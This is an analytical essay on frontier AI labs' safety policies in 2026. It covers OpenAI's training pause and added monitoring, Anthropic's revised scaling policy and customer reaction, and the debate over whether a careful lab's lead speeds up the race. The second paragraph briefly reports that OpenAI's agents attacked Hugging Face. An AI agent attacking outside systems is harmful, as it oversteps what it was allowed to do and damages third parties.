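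OpenAI became stricter in the summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

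This happened six months after Anthropic had argued that a lab should not bind itself to stop alone. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the first signs that Astra might reach the critical level, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development. That is some evidence that a fixed threshold can still make a lab stop. The other was that OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, so it might have paused without any written policy. A few weeks' delay would also set a lab back much less than the open-ended pause that Anthropic feared.

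### Whether buyers reacted

No business customer appears to have left Anthropic or complained publicly because it withdrew its best-known safety promise. Some should have objected if they were paying for the company's care about catastrophic risks. The share of American businesses in Ramp's data that paid Anthropic rose by 6.2 percentage points in March, the first full month after the change.

The timing makes this a poor test. Anthropic published version 3.0 on a Tuesday, Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand that Thursday, and the government began to punish the company on Friday. Any loss of customers who disliked the new policy would be hidden by gains from those who admired the refusal or wanted a coding tool. If 5 percent of Anthropic's business customers had left because of the revision, its market share would have fallen by about 1.2 points, which the other gains would easily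 have concealed. Cancellations would be more informative than market share, because a loss of that size would have more than doubled the usual monthly rate of about 4 percent.

Business customers spoke up about the data retention rule, which affected their own data, but not about the promise to pause. Their silence suggests that the promise mattered much less to them, as the economic models would predict. It could also mean that they saw nothing to object to yet, since the change concerned future models and left the current safeguards in place.

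Claude reached the top of the App Store four days after Anthropic dropped the promise, partly because consumers admired the company for standing by its principles. Most of them had probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A rival could reasonably conclude that taking a stand on a public controversy improves a lab's reputation far more than a strict framework does.

Any commercial penalty was too small to stop Anthropic's rise. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September the company was preparing to go public, had posted two consecutive profitable quarters and was outcompeting OpenAI.

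### Whether a careful lab's success speeds up the race

Karpf pointed out that the man calling for a slower race was also winning it. Critics think these facts are connected. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, and that this draws other labs into both races. This might be worthwhile if the safest practices on offer were good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are still woefully inadequate, in which case rivals speed up without becoming safe.

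The way Anthropic succeeded strengthens the objection. Its growth came largely from coding, and OpenAI responded by focusing on coding and business customers. But coding ability also helps labs build the next generation of AI. In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this feedback, and gave this as one of two reasons for slowing down. Rivals that copy Anthropic's best-selling product are therefore also investing in the capability that worries him.

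Amodei accepts part of this. In November he wrote that a leading lab can do more to raise other labs' standards, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also rejects the alternatives, arguing that a lab that refused to build the technology would leave it to others, possibly authoritarian governments. Anthropic made a similar case in June, when the newspaper Dawn quoted it as saying that a pause by one lab would change who led but would not create the wider process needed to manage the risk.

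Much of the disagreement depends on how far ahead a lab has to be for rivals to follow it. Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz argues from this that Anthropic should settle for second place or a tie. History gives Mowshowitz some support, since OpenAI followed Anthropic's framework within three months in 2023, long before Anthropic led in business sales. Recruitment, which Amodei considers the most reliable channel, depends on a lab's reputation among researchers as well as its revenue. But OpenAI matched the pledge on embedded evaluators within a day in 2026, when Anthropic was in the lead, so a strong market position may make rivals respond faster.

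It is also uncertain how much Anthropic adds to a race that would exist without it. OpenAI and Google were already competing, and OpenAI would probably have built coding agents anyway. Losing ground also does not always make a lab less careful. OpenAI trailed Anthropic in Ramp's figures when it paused training in August. In September Sam Altman backed Amodei's call for pacing. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

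Anthropic and OpenAI now both want rules that would also bind their competitors. Of the three steps in Amodei's September plan, Anthropic committed to only one alone, the embedded evaluators, which hardly slow a lab down. Limits on the pace of progress would have to wait for agreement among companies and governments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made a similar distinction, with an unconditional promise to take the less burdensome precautions and a promise to take the more burdensome ones only if others did too. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for the industry.
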